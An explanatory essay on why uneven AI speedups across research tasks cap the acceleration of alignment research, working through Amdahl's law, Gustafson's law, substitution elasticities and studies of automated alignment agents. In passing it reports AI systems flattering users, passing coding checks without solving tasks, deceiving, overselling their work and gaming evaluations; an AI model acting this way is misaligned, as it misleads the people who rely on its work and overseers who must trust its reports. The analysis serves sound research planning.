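# How uneven automation limits the speedup of alignment research

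## Alignment research as a set of tasks

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. A developer first trains a language model on a large body of text, then trains it further to answer questions, write software and refuse certain requests. The further training can go wrong in ways that an ordinary test of skill would miss. A model may tell users what they want to hear, or learn to pass the checks on a programming exercise without solving it. Alignment researchers look for such failures, try to explain them and devise training methods that remove them. Some also study how people could supervise a system whose reasoning they can no longer follow.

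AI systems now do part of this research. An AI research agent is a language model that works through a problem in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, web search and a computer on which it can train other models. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Each agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and analysed the results in its own closed-off computing environment, then posted its findings and code to a forum that the other agents could read. A separate server scored submissions from 0 (no better than the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as a strong model trained on correct answers). The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000, whereas two of the researchers had reached 0.23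 after spending seven days tuning older methods. But when the group tried one of the agents' best ideas on Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The group attributed this partly to the limits of its own attempt.

### The plan to automate the work

Laboratories want agents to do more of this work because they are short of people. Joe Carlsmith argued in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that if alignment needs a lot of labour, it may need it quickly, and human researchers are slow and few. Wen and colleagues note that the time researchers spend on well-specified problems leaves less for the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement. Agents are also easy to multiply. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that recruiting more AI researchers only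 takes more chips.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and one of its stated reasons is that such a system could also do alignment research.

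*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is critical of the handover, but gives the clearest account of how it might go. In its sketch, developers first build agents that can do empirical work, such as writing code and designing evaluations, and check that these agents are not pursuing a hidden goal. The agents then help gather evidence about the next, more capable generation. Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, a judgement based on all the evidence of how likely the new model is to be misaligned. If the assessment is good enough, the new model joins the agents that assess its successor. Early on, people set the targets and assemble the assessments themselves. Later, the agents invent new research methods and measures, and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. Bowkis and colleagues think this could produce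 convincing but wrong assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

Alignment research consists of several tasks, and a project needs all of them. AI cuts the human time needed for some of these tasks far more than for others. The tasks it speeds up least therefore take up most of the remaining time and limit how much faster the whole project can go.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, expresses this as a formula, but Leike had already made the same basic point to Filan in 2023. He expected laboratories to hand one type of task after another to AI while people concentrated on the rest. He thought AI would have to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks to multiply research output ten, a hundred or a thousand times. OpenAI similarly predicted in 2026 that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

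The argument rests on jaggedness, researchers' term for the uneven competence of AI across tasks that people find similarly hard. In 2023, Leike gave the example that language models were far better than people at translation and recalling facts, but worse at arithmetic. Arithmetic is no longer a weakness, so any list of slow tasks can go out of date. Competence also varies with the size of a task. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, AI systems oversell their work or stop early mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

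### Five component tasks and one small study

Most of the work in an alignment project falls into five tasks. *Formulating problems* means turning a worry, such as that models deceive people, into a question that an experiment or a proof could settle. *Choosing directions* means deciding which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, whether for a whole field or for next week's experiment. *Reading and synthesising literature* means finding out what others have tried and what their results show when taken together. *Coding and running experiments* includes writing programs, building datasets, training models and fixing whatever breaks. *Interpreting results* means working out what the findings imply about the method under test and about whether a model is safe. Researchers do not do these tasks in a fixed order, because a strange result can send them back to the literature or show that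 they asked the wrong question.

The August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* is small enough to follow through all five. In it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, in small models, one kind at a time.

Human researchers formulated the problem. They defined deception as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false, and they chose Gemma-2-2B as the model to repair. They also chose the benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. The agents worked to improve the model's scores on a handful of benchmarks, and the researchers kept one more hidden from them. The researchers graded a method on each benchmark by the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved, or (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), where the baseline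 is the model's score before the repair. For example, a method that raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8 gets 0.5. They combined these fractions by a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved got zero overall.

Next, four "librarian" agents compiled a survey of earlier methods, and every research agent read it and ran a fresh web search before each attempt. People had already decided that deception was worth working on. To choose a direction within that topic, five agents worked in parallel, and each ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up its top choice as a short paper before it saw any result. The agent then wrote a training program, a second AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as training on benchmark data, and the program ran for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. An evaluator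 returned the score, the agent posted it to a shared leaderboard, and the cycle repeated for up to 48 hours.

The agents interpreted their own scores to decide what to try next. Determining whether the repaired model had become more honest, or only better at those tests, required more evidence from a benchmark the agents had never seen, a simulated conversation audit called Petri, and a repeat on a model 4.5 times larger. The best method held up on all three. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that audits like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that the team did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

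In this study, agents did nearly everything between the framing of the question and the final judgement. This is a favourable case because public benchmarks already exist for these failures, which is not true of much alignment work, and Chen and colleagues picked it partly for that reason.

### Two published divisions of AI research

The five tasks are one way to divide the work. The research group Epoch AI has published two others, both for AI research in general.

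*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. The work they described fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communication, and studying other work. Six of the eight stressed that planning and creating hypotheses matter enormously to a project, but their accounts suggested that these take few dedicated hours, while engineering and debugging take many. All eight expected coding and debugging to be easier to automate than forming hypotheses or analysing results.

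The forecasts in the interviews were soon out of date. Two participants thought that within five years agents would write and run experiments from a plain-language description, while another called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound. About seventeen months later, Leike (2026) reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all the research code in his work at Anthropic. His account of how researchers spend their time agrees with Owen's, however. Decisions that call for research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort, take up only a very small fraction of the hours his colleagues spend on alignment research. If that is right, the tasks that remain slow could still allow a large speedup, at least while those decisions take so little time.

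Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a newer division, a task list modeled on a database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks. It sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate). The compilers split a task in two whenever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times. They divided tasks that need taste especially finely, since people disagree most about those. They also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement. They call the ratings quite subjective, and they warn that a list drawn from human workflows would fail to capture the work if AI systems came to do research in a quite different way.

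| Component task | Area in Owen's interviews | Category in Epoch AI's 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating problems | Creating hypotheses | Decide; design |
| Choosing directions | Creating hypotheses | Decide |
| Reading and synthesising literature | Studying other work | Analyze (external work) |
| Coding and running experiments | Designing experiments; running experiments | Design (engineering specifications); build; run |
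| Interpreting results | Analysing results | Analyze (experiments, models, deployment) |

Both of Epoch AI's ways of dividing up research include communication. It has no row of its own here because it is part of all five tasks. Some of it may also disappear, since Epoch AI suggests that agents may not need to write each other memos.

OpenAI has used the newer list to sort the text its coding agents produced by category. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a decision takes few words to write down even when an agent makes it.

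Neither division was made with alignment in mind. Owen recruited mainly people who build large models or make them more capable, and the newer list describes the research workflow of a frontier AI company. Both sets of headings group checking whether a training run improved a score with judging whether a model that scores well is safe. Capabilities researchers can often stop at the score, but alignment researchers need to know how a model will act in situations too dangerous to try out, and every available test is a proxy for that. Neither set of headings has a separate entry for combining many such tests, with their shared assumptions, into an overall safety assessment.

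### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024 Leike introduced a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that applies across all these lists. As Bowkis and colleagues restate it, a crisp task has clear success criteria, so people can verify the answer and experts reliably agree on it. Examples are proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do over what a research paper implies. The two are ends of a spectrum. A fuzzy task need not be difficult, since most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to say exactly how. The serious problems come from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

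This distinction partly explains jaggedness. Developers improve models by rewarding good answers, which they can do almost automatically when the task is crisp. Leike reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team had aimed much of its 2025 research at them. *Benchmarking real work*, from May 2026, argues that benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks and so might overestimate what AI can do on long projects.

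Crisp and fuzzy tasks don't divide neatly into coding and interpretation. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke another model into misbehaving. The task looks crisp, but the agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Interpretation also varies in how fuzzy it is. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work they check whether a metric improved, and in "normal science" they use the methods by which other empirical fields judge their results. They have little way to evaluate conceptual research except by thinking about it. Carlsmith holds that much alignment research is normal science and is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate it, but he is more worried about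 conceptual research.

Researchers can also move a problem towards the crisp end by building a measure for it. Leike lists several areas of alignment where he thinks this has worked, including the weak-teacher problem that the nine agents worked on in April 2026. Somebody still has to build the measure, and Wen and colleagues concluded from that study that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them. Clark (2026), discussing the same study in *Import AI 454*, wrote that the remaining human role is to set research directions, and that once machines can do that effectively, people will have no meaningful part left in work of this kind.

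## How unequal speedups combine across a project

Computer designers faced the problem of uneven speedups in the 1960s, when some proposed building faster machines by joining many processors together. Amdahl (1967) argued that they would gain less than they hoped. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed in production work went on what he called data management housekeeping, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. These steps seemed to have to run one after another, so extra processors could not divide them up. Amdahl thought that designers of a single-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping, but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. That would limit the machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor, however fast the rest of the work became. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped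 up by nearly as much.

Amdahl's paper has one figure and no equations. Other people turned its argument into the formula that engineers now call Amdahl's law. The formula applies to any process with several parts, whether processors or researchers do the work.

### The formula and the ceiling

Suppose that a project takes T days of researchers' time without AI. Call the share of that time that goes on the first task w₁, the share that goes on the second w₂, and so on, so that the shares add up to 1. Without AI the first task takes w₁T days. With a task speedup of s₁ it takes w₁T/s₁ days. Adding up the tasks gives a new total of T × (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ). The overall speedup is the old total divided by the new one, and T cancels:

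overall speedup = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ)

A project's overall speedup is the harmonic mean of the speedups on its tasks, weighted by the share of time each task originally took. It is lower than the ordinary weighted average unless every task speeds up equally, because speeding up an already fast task saves little additional time.

In the simplest case, AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and does nothing for the rest. The overall speedup is then 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), which approaches a ceiling of 1 / (1 − p) as s grows. The ceiling is 2 when AI speeds up 50 percent of the work, 10 at 90 percent, and 100 at 99 percent. Much of the gain comes from the first increases in s. At 90 percent, a tenfold task speedup gives 5.3 overall and a hundredfold one gives 9.2.

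Leike's figures of 99 and 99.9 percent match this ceiling if they are shares of time. Shares of the number of tasks would not work, because 99 small tasks out of a hundred could together take less time than the remaining one.

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) used the ceiling to argue against the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast in which AI eventually speeds up AI research 250-fold and then 2,000-fold. The discussion below it, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, gives a simple example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work, and AI gives no help with ten of them. At least 1 percent of the work then stays at the old speed, so research can speed up at most 100-fold. One reply pointed out that AI could raise this limit without being better than people at those ten activities. If it did them equally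 well but 30 times faster, the limit would be 3,000-fold. The two sides then disagreed about whether AI would be so poor at some activities that no number of fast copies would help.

The ceiling also holds only while the slow tasks stay slow. Amdahl granted that engineers had repeatedly overcome bottlenecks, even though it was hard at the time to see how they would overcome the next one.

### An invented project

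The figures in this table are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic. The project takes 100 researcher-days without AI, half of them spent coding and running experiments.

| Component task | Days without AI | Task speedup | Days with AI | Share of time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulating problems | 10 | 1.25 | 8 | 24% |
| Choosing directions | 10 | 1.25 | 8 | 24% |
| Reading and synthesising literature | 10 | 5 | 2 | 6% |
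| Coding and running experiments | 50 | 10 | 5 | 15% |
| Interpreting results | 20 | 2 | 10 | 30% |
| Whole project | 100 | 3.0 | 33 | 100% |

The project now takes 33 days, an overall speedup of 3.0. The weighted average of the five task speedups is 6.15, which overstates the overall speedup by a factor of about two.

Coding now takes only five days, so an agent that did all of it instantly would cut the project to 28 days and raise the overall speedup to 3.6. Raising the speedup on interpretation from 2 to 4 also saves five days and gives the same overall speedup. Doubling the speedups on formulation and directions from 1.25 to 2.5 saves eight days and raises the overall speedup to 4.0. The gain from the next improvement depends on how long a task takes now, so the 50 days that coding originally took no longer matter.

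Formulating problems and choosing directions have become faster, but their combined share of the time has grown from 20 to 48 percent because the other tasks sped up more. OpenAI's prediction that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort follows from this arithmetic alone. A researcher who spends half the week deciding what to do may just have good tools for everything else.

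*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation for a hypothetical three-year biomedical project. The project has 24 months of cognitive work, such as analysis and writing, and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for biological processes, such as cell growth, which nothing can shorten. Speeding up only the cognitive work a hundredfold cuts the project from 36 months to 12.2, about a threefold gain. Speeding up only the laboratory work 25-fold, apart from the waiting, gives a 1.3-fold gain. Doing both cuts the project to 3.6 months, a tenfold gain, which is far more than the roughly fourfold gain from multiplying the two separate gains. Each speedup gives a larger gain once the other is in place, because the time it saves is then a larger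 share of what remains. With both in place, the three months of waiting grow from 8 to 83 percent of the project.

The task speedups in that example are guesses at what future systems might do, based on the higher figures in published reports. Seven of the eight senior biomedical researchers the team consulted thought the hundredfold figure was too high for generating hypotheses. Errors in the inputs carry through to the formula's result, and errors about the slow tasks distort it most. In the invented project, if the true speedup on coding were 20 rather than 10, the overall figure would rise only from 3.0 to 3.3.

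### Whether the slowest task sets the pace

The invented project speeds up by a factor of 3.0 if staff can change tasks. If they can't, it speeds up by only 1.25, the same as the two tasks that improve least. This second case fits the common summary of Amdahl's law, that a process can go no faster than its slowest step.

A hypothetical institute with 100 researchers finishes one such project every day. Fifty of them code and run experiments, 20 interpret results, and ten work on each of the other three tasks. With AI, the coders could handle ten projects a day and the interpreters two, but the people who formulate problems and choose directions could handle only 1.25. If everyone stays in the same post, the institute finishes 1.25 projects a day, and its coders are idle seven-eighths of the time. When the staff at each stage is fixed, the slowest stage limits the output of the whole institute.

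If the institute can move its 100 researchers between tasks, it can finish 3.0 projects a day, because each project needs 33 researcher-days. It would put about 24 people on formulating problems, another 24 on choosing directions and 30 on interpretation, and keep 15 on coding and six on literature.

The higher figure assumes that former coders are as good at choosing directions as the people who already do it, which is a demanding assumption. But even if only ten of the 50 coders can retrain, and they split evenly between formulation and directions, output rises from 1.25 to almost 1.9 projects a day. A researcher who does all five tasks alone is already close to the movable case, whereas a laboratory with separate engineering and research teams starts nearer the fixed one. How much the bottleneck limits a given laboratory in practice therefore depends largely on its hiring and training.

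### What the formula takes for granted

The figure of 3.0 assumes that a project needs the same mix of work with AI as without it. Researchers who can make up for a shortage of good ideas by running more experiments will do better than the formula predicts. Some evidence suggests that the mix does change. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, calculated that if coding used to take half their time and the other work were a strict bottleneck, their code output could at most have doubled. Some of the extra code may be padding or of little use, but the reported increase is four times that limit.

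Adding up the time each task takes gives the total researcher-days, but it gives the calendar time only if the tasks happen one after another. When tasks overlap, the finishing date depends on the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before it. Speeding up a task outside that chain saves labour but does not bring the finishing date forward. For example, if a researcher reads papers while waiting for a model to train, having AI do the reading will not finish the project sooner.

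The formula also assumes that the quality of the work stays the same, but better work on one task can shrink another. Suppose that AI sped up the choice of directions in the invented project only as much as the table shows, but improved the choices so much that half as many experiments were enough. Coding would then take 2.5 days and interpretation five, and the overall speedup would be 3.9. AI 2027's forecasters made a similar argument. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up at all, they argued, AI that picked much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress, although Amdahl's law would set the ceiling at 2. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that AI research consists of many different activities, and that a gain in one will not compensate for all the others. Both points seem right. A time-based ceiling can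 be too low, but 2,000-fold speedups would need this kind of compensation in almost every activity.

Finally, the formula leaves out new tasks, such as the checking that agents' work requires. Five days of checking would lengthen the invented project from 33 days to 38 and lower the overall speedup to 2.6. A perfect, instantaneous coding agent would have saved the same number of days.

### Gustafson's law

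Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported that three physics programs at Sandia National Laboratories ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one. He put the sequential part of those programs at 0.4 to 0.8 percent. With shares of that size, Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of only about 110 to 200.

Engineers with a faster machine usually enlarge the problem instead of rerunning the old one. They use a finer grid or simulate more steps, until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the job grows with the machine, while sequential chores such as loading the program stay much the same. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and let the problem grow. If a is the share of the parallel machine's running time spent on sequential work, and N is the number of processors, then a single processor would need a + (1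 − a)N times as long for the same enlarged job. With 1,024 processors and a sequential share of 0.5 percent, the speedup is about 1,019.

The two laws agree on the arithmetic, but Amdahl's uses the sequential share of the old job, while Gustafson's uses the sequential share of time on the new machine. A single processor would spend only a tiny share of its time on the sequential part of the enlarged job, and putting that share into Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,019.

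Under Gustafson's approach, researchers in the invented project keep their old timetable and do more work within it. In 100 days they do what used to take 500 days of coding, 50 of reading, 40 of interpretation, and 12.5 each of formulation and directions. That adds up to 615 days of work at the old pace, a speedup of 6.15, which is again the ordinary weighted average. But they have ten times as many experiments and only a quarter more questions to investigate, so it would be odd to say they have made 6.15 times as much progress.

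METR (2026) names these quantities and illustrates them with a software engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, spending one hour on each. AI then halves the time for a code change. The old day's work now takes six hours, so the *uplift on old tasks* is 33 percent. If the engineer still spends half the day on each activity, the new output is four documents and eight code changes. That would have taken 12 hours before, so the *uplift on new tasks* is 50 percent. The gain in value lies between the two.

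The lower bound holds because people can always repeat the old mix of work at the faster rate, and have reason to change the mix only if another is worth more. The upper bound holds because they could have done a smaller version of the new mix before AI came, and chose not to. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove both bounds for cases where doubling every task doubles the value of the whole. The proof assumes that people divide their time sensibly, and METR warns that the order of the bounds can reverse when people misjudge where AI helps them. If they do divide their time sensibly, staff can move, and no new chores appear, researchers should gain at least Amdahl's figure for a given set of task speedups. In the invented project, they should gain a factor of between 3.0 and 6.15.

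The upper figure can be far too high. Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for things that people do in quantity only because AI has made them easy. One of them started building personal apps when Claude became able to produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months, so the time saving looks enormous, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him. The same may be true of the experiments when an alignment team runs a hundred variants because each takes almost no effort.

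Time shares need similar care, because AI changes them. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) considers a fivefold speedup on a task that takes 10 percent of a person's time. If the task took 10 percent before AI, the gain for a fixed mix of work is 8.7 percent. If it takes 10 percent with AI, it used to take five times as long, and the gain is 40 percent. Leike made his remark about how little time research taste takes up in 2026, when AI already wrote most of his code. That makes it closer to a share measured with AI, and more encouraging than the same remark would have been in 2021. If decisions that rely on research taste took 5 percent of the time today and everything else could become instantaneous, the work could still become 20 times faster than it is now.

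The same ambiguity affects company surveys. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain among staff using its model Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replied that the number's meaning was unclear. Last week's work might have taken four times as long without AI, but that work included tasks people chose because they had AI. A stricter measure is how much faster all employees would have to work, without any AI, to be equally productive. The reply's low-confidence guess for that was about 1.55 times.

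### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, puts human judgement where Amdahl had sequential instructions. The model treats a piece of work as a series of E small decisions. A decision is novel if the agent cannot reliably predict what the person in charge wants, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the share of decisions that are novel. The person has to spell out each novel decision, at a cost of one unit of effort. On top of that come average costs per decision for checking the agent's output (c_v), correcting its errors (c_c) and dividing the work into pieces that an agent can handle (c_d). Total human effort H is then:

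H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The novel share ν corresponds to 1 − p in Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the decisions are novel, human effort can fall at most tenfold, even if everything else takes none. Liang applies this to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90 percent of scientific labour is routine and 10 percent is insight that has to come in sequence, the maximum speedup is tenfold. That is consistent with ten years but rules out five, though the 90/10 split is an assumption.

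In this model, doubling the size of a job doubles the human effort it needs. A better agent lowers the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the job because a person has to keep checking for errors. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To keep an 80 percent chance of no mistakes between checks, a person has to check the work every 22 steps, so a longer job needs proportionately more checks.

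The model differs here from Gustafson, who found that the slow part of a job hardly grows when the job does. Which of them is right probably depends on the kind of research. Running an existing deception test on a hundred more models requires few new judgements, so Gustafson's law is the better guide there, but it fits less well when researchers design a hundred new tests, which requires many.

Human effort also depends on how easily a machine can check the answers, which links the model to the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. When 30 percent of decisions are novel, Liang's formula gives 0.37 units of human effort per decision if nothing can be checked automatically and 0.08 if everything can. The constants are made up, but they show how a fuzzy task could need several times as much human effort as a crisp one with the same amount of novelty.

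As Liang acknowledges, the paper comes close to assuming its result that effort grows in proportion to the size of the job, and its simulations only work out the consequences. The paper is most useful for its account of how the assumptions could fail. One general instruction may settle many later decisions, which would reduce the effort of specifying the work. Automated tests or formal proofs may remove most of the checking. Most importantly, agents in the model do not learn during a task. If the novel share fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, the effort of specifying a job would grow only with the logarithm of its size. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, though in March 2026 the paper found no system that learned in this way. The novel share also shrinks from one generation of agents to the next, as new decisions become routine.

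Most of the supporting evidence Liang cites comes from AI tools of early and mid 2025. It includes a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI than without it. METR's later attempt to repeat the trial became unreliable because programmers refused to work without AI.

The model also fits some parts of alignment research better than others. It counts a decision as novel when the agent cannot tell what a person wants. That suits choosing research directions, which is partly a matter of priorities. It suits interpreting results less well, because what an experiment shows does not depend on what the researcher wants. An agent could in principle judge the result better than the researcher and disagree with them. The remaining human work would then be deciding whether to believe the agent. Liang argues that even learning how far to trust an agent takes experience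 in proportion to the amount of work the agent does.

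## When fast tasks can make up for slow ones

Researchers routinely substitute one task for another, which Amdahl's formula doesn't account for. Suppose a team has many candidate methods for making a model more honest, and 5 percent of them work. A researcher with excellent taste can pick methods that work 15 percent of the time. If successes are independent, trying six of that researcher's picks gives a 62 percent chance of finding at least one that works, while trying 20 methods at random gives a 64 percent chance. If agents can run the extra experiments with almost no added time or expense, the team can do about as well without the researcher's taste.

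The exchange also works in the other direction, since good taste saves this team 14 experiments. That saving matters more when experiments are expensive. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes AI research as hit-and-miss and says that testing an idea means training a new model from scratch. One commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* guessed that the median employee of an AI company gets about a tenth as much out of the same computing power as the best one. On that view, AI with much better taste and flawless coding could make a fixed budget of experiments more than a hundred times as useful.

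If extra work on fast tasks can replace some of the work on slow ones, Amdahl's ceiling can be too low, either slightly or by orders of magnitude, depending on how well the fast work replaces the slow work.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to describe how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose AI makes one task take 1 percent less time relative to another. Researchers who divide their time sensibly will then do about σ percent more of the faster task relative to the other. When σ is zero, they keep the old proportions, because extra work of one kind is useless without the other. Kwa compares this case to left and right shoes. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra work on one task helps, but each addition helps less, and the slow task still puts a ceiling on the overall speedup. When σ is 1 or more, there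 is no ceiling. Kwa compares tasks with a high σ to butter and margarine.

Kwa's formula for two tasks extends to any number of them. If w is each task's share of the time before AI and s is its task speedup, then:

overall speedup = (w₁s₁^(σ−1) + w₂s₂^(σ−1) + … + wₙsₙ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to zero gives Amdahl's formula again, which produced an overall speedup of 3.0 for the invented project. With the same task speedups, the overall speedup is 3.7 when σ is 0.5 and approaches 4.5 as σ approaches 1. When σ is 2, the formula becomes the ordinary weighted average, which is 6.15. Substitution therefore makes only a moderate difference to a project like this one, where AI speeds up every task at least a little and none more than tenfold. It matters far more when some tasks come to take almost no time and others do not speed up at all.

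### A model with tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli (2026) works out that extreme case in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which is about whether AI research could speed itself up. Tadepalli objects that earlier growth models add up researchers as if enough weak ones could replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

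In the model, research consists of a large number of tasks that each took the same amount of human time before AI. AI can do a share α of these tasks. The work done on that share is the sum of human and AI labour, while only humans can do the rest. L is the total human labour available, and X is the total AI labour, measured as the number of human researchers it is equivalent to.

Research output R combines the work r done on each task:

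R = (average of r^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so output depends mostly on the tasks that receive little work. Before AI, every task receives an amount of work L, and output is also L.

The laboratory then assigns its people and its AI labour so as to get the most output. If AI labour is plentiful, it covers all the tasks it can do, and everyone moves to the tasks that remain. Each of those now gets L/(1 − α), which is ten times as much human work as before if α is 0.9. As AI labour grows without limit, the automated tasks drop out of the average and output approaches:

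ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ = 0.5, the inner exponent is −1 and R is a harmonic mean, so the result is easy to check by hand. If α = 0.9, the human tasks are a tenth of the total and each gets 10L, so they add 0.1/(10L), or 1/(100L), to the sum. The automated tasks add nothing, so inverting the sum gives 100L, a hundredfold speedup.

When σ = 0, the ceiling is L/(1 − α), the same as in Amdahl's law. The table shows the overall speedup for different amounts of AI labour when AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, calculated from Tadepalli's formulas.

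| σ | AI labour worth 10 times the human staff | AI labour worth 100 times the human staff | Unlimited AI labour (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 26 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 55 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 11 | 68 | 366 |

Moving everybody onto the remaining tenth of the tasks multiplies the speedup by ten in every row, regardless of substitution. Substitution supplies the rest of each ceiling, a factor of 37 when σ is 0.61. If people could not change tasks, the ceiling would be 37 at that σ, and there would be no speedup if σ were zero.

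The first column of results barely changes from top to bottom. Output in this model can never exceed L + X, so AI labour worth ten times the staff allows at most an elevenfold speedup, however well the tasks substitute for each other. The speedup also approaches its ceiling of 366 slowly. AI labour worth a thousand times the staff gives a speedup of 207, and ten thousand times gives 315. Anyone who uses a high elasticity to dismiss Amdahl's argument is therefore also assuming a very large supply of AI labour.

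### Where the value of 0.61 comes from

Tadepalli took 0.61 from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the world economy. *GATE* had no measurements of research tasks either. It started from a study that put the long-run elasticity for whole economies between 0.45 and 0.87, converted both ends of that range into the exponent used in its equations, and took a value roughly in the middle. Those economy-wide estimates concern how easily capital replaces labour. Tadepalli acknowledges that "No estimate of σ exists" for research tasks, and notes that similar growth models use 0.5 and 0.67.

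The ceiling is very sensitive to the choice of elasticity. With 90 percent of tasks automated, an elasticity of 0.45 gives a ceiling of 66, while 0.87 gives 49 million. Even rounding matters, since using the exact midpoint of the two exponents, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.59, would lower the ceiling from 366 to 287. The ceiling varies too much to support a forecast of how fast research will go, but the calculation does show that Amdahl's limit of 10 is a special case.

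Kwa has somewhat more direct evidence from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. If coding used to take half of contributors' time, an elasticity of 0.3 would mean that they now write about 114 times as much code per hour but spend only 3.5 percent of their time on it, which he finds implausible. An elasticity of 0.5 would mean that they write 23 times as much per hour and spend 17 percent of their time on it. He thinks the true speedup is smaller and the true share of time larger, so he concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

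Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and the evidence depends on what a line of code is worth. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded by the trial's central estimate of 1.83 times, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. With Kwa's limit of 23 on the coding speedup unchanged, that would reduce the lower bound on σ to about 0.3, which would still rule out zero. Kwa also concedes that people may write more code because it has become fun, in which case the rise is weaker evidence of what the code contributes to research.

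None of this evidence comes from alignment research. An economy can replace labour with capital over decades, partly because people start buying different goods. A laboratory that has to decide within weeks whether a model is safe has fewer ways to adjust. Kwa's estimate is closer to alignment research, but it covers only substitution between coding and the other work that Anthropic's contributors do.

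### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's main result is that capability and efficiency have to improve together. *Capability* here means the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* means how much work AI gets done per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant, but the human tasks still limit output. If only capability improves, that limit rises, but the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks, and output cannot exceed L + X.

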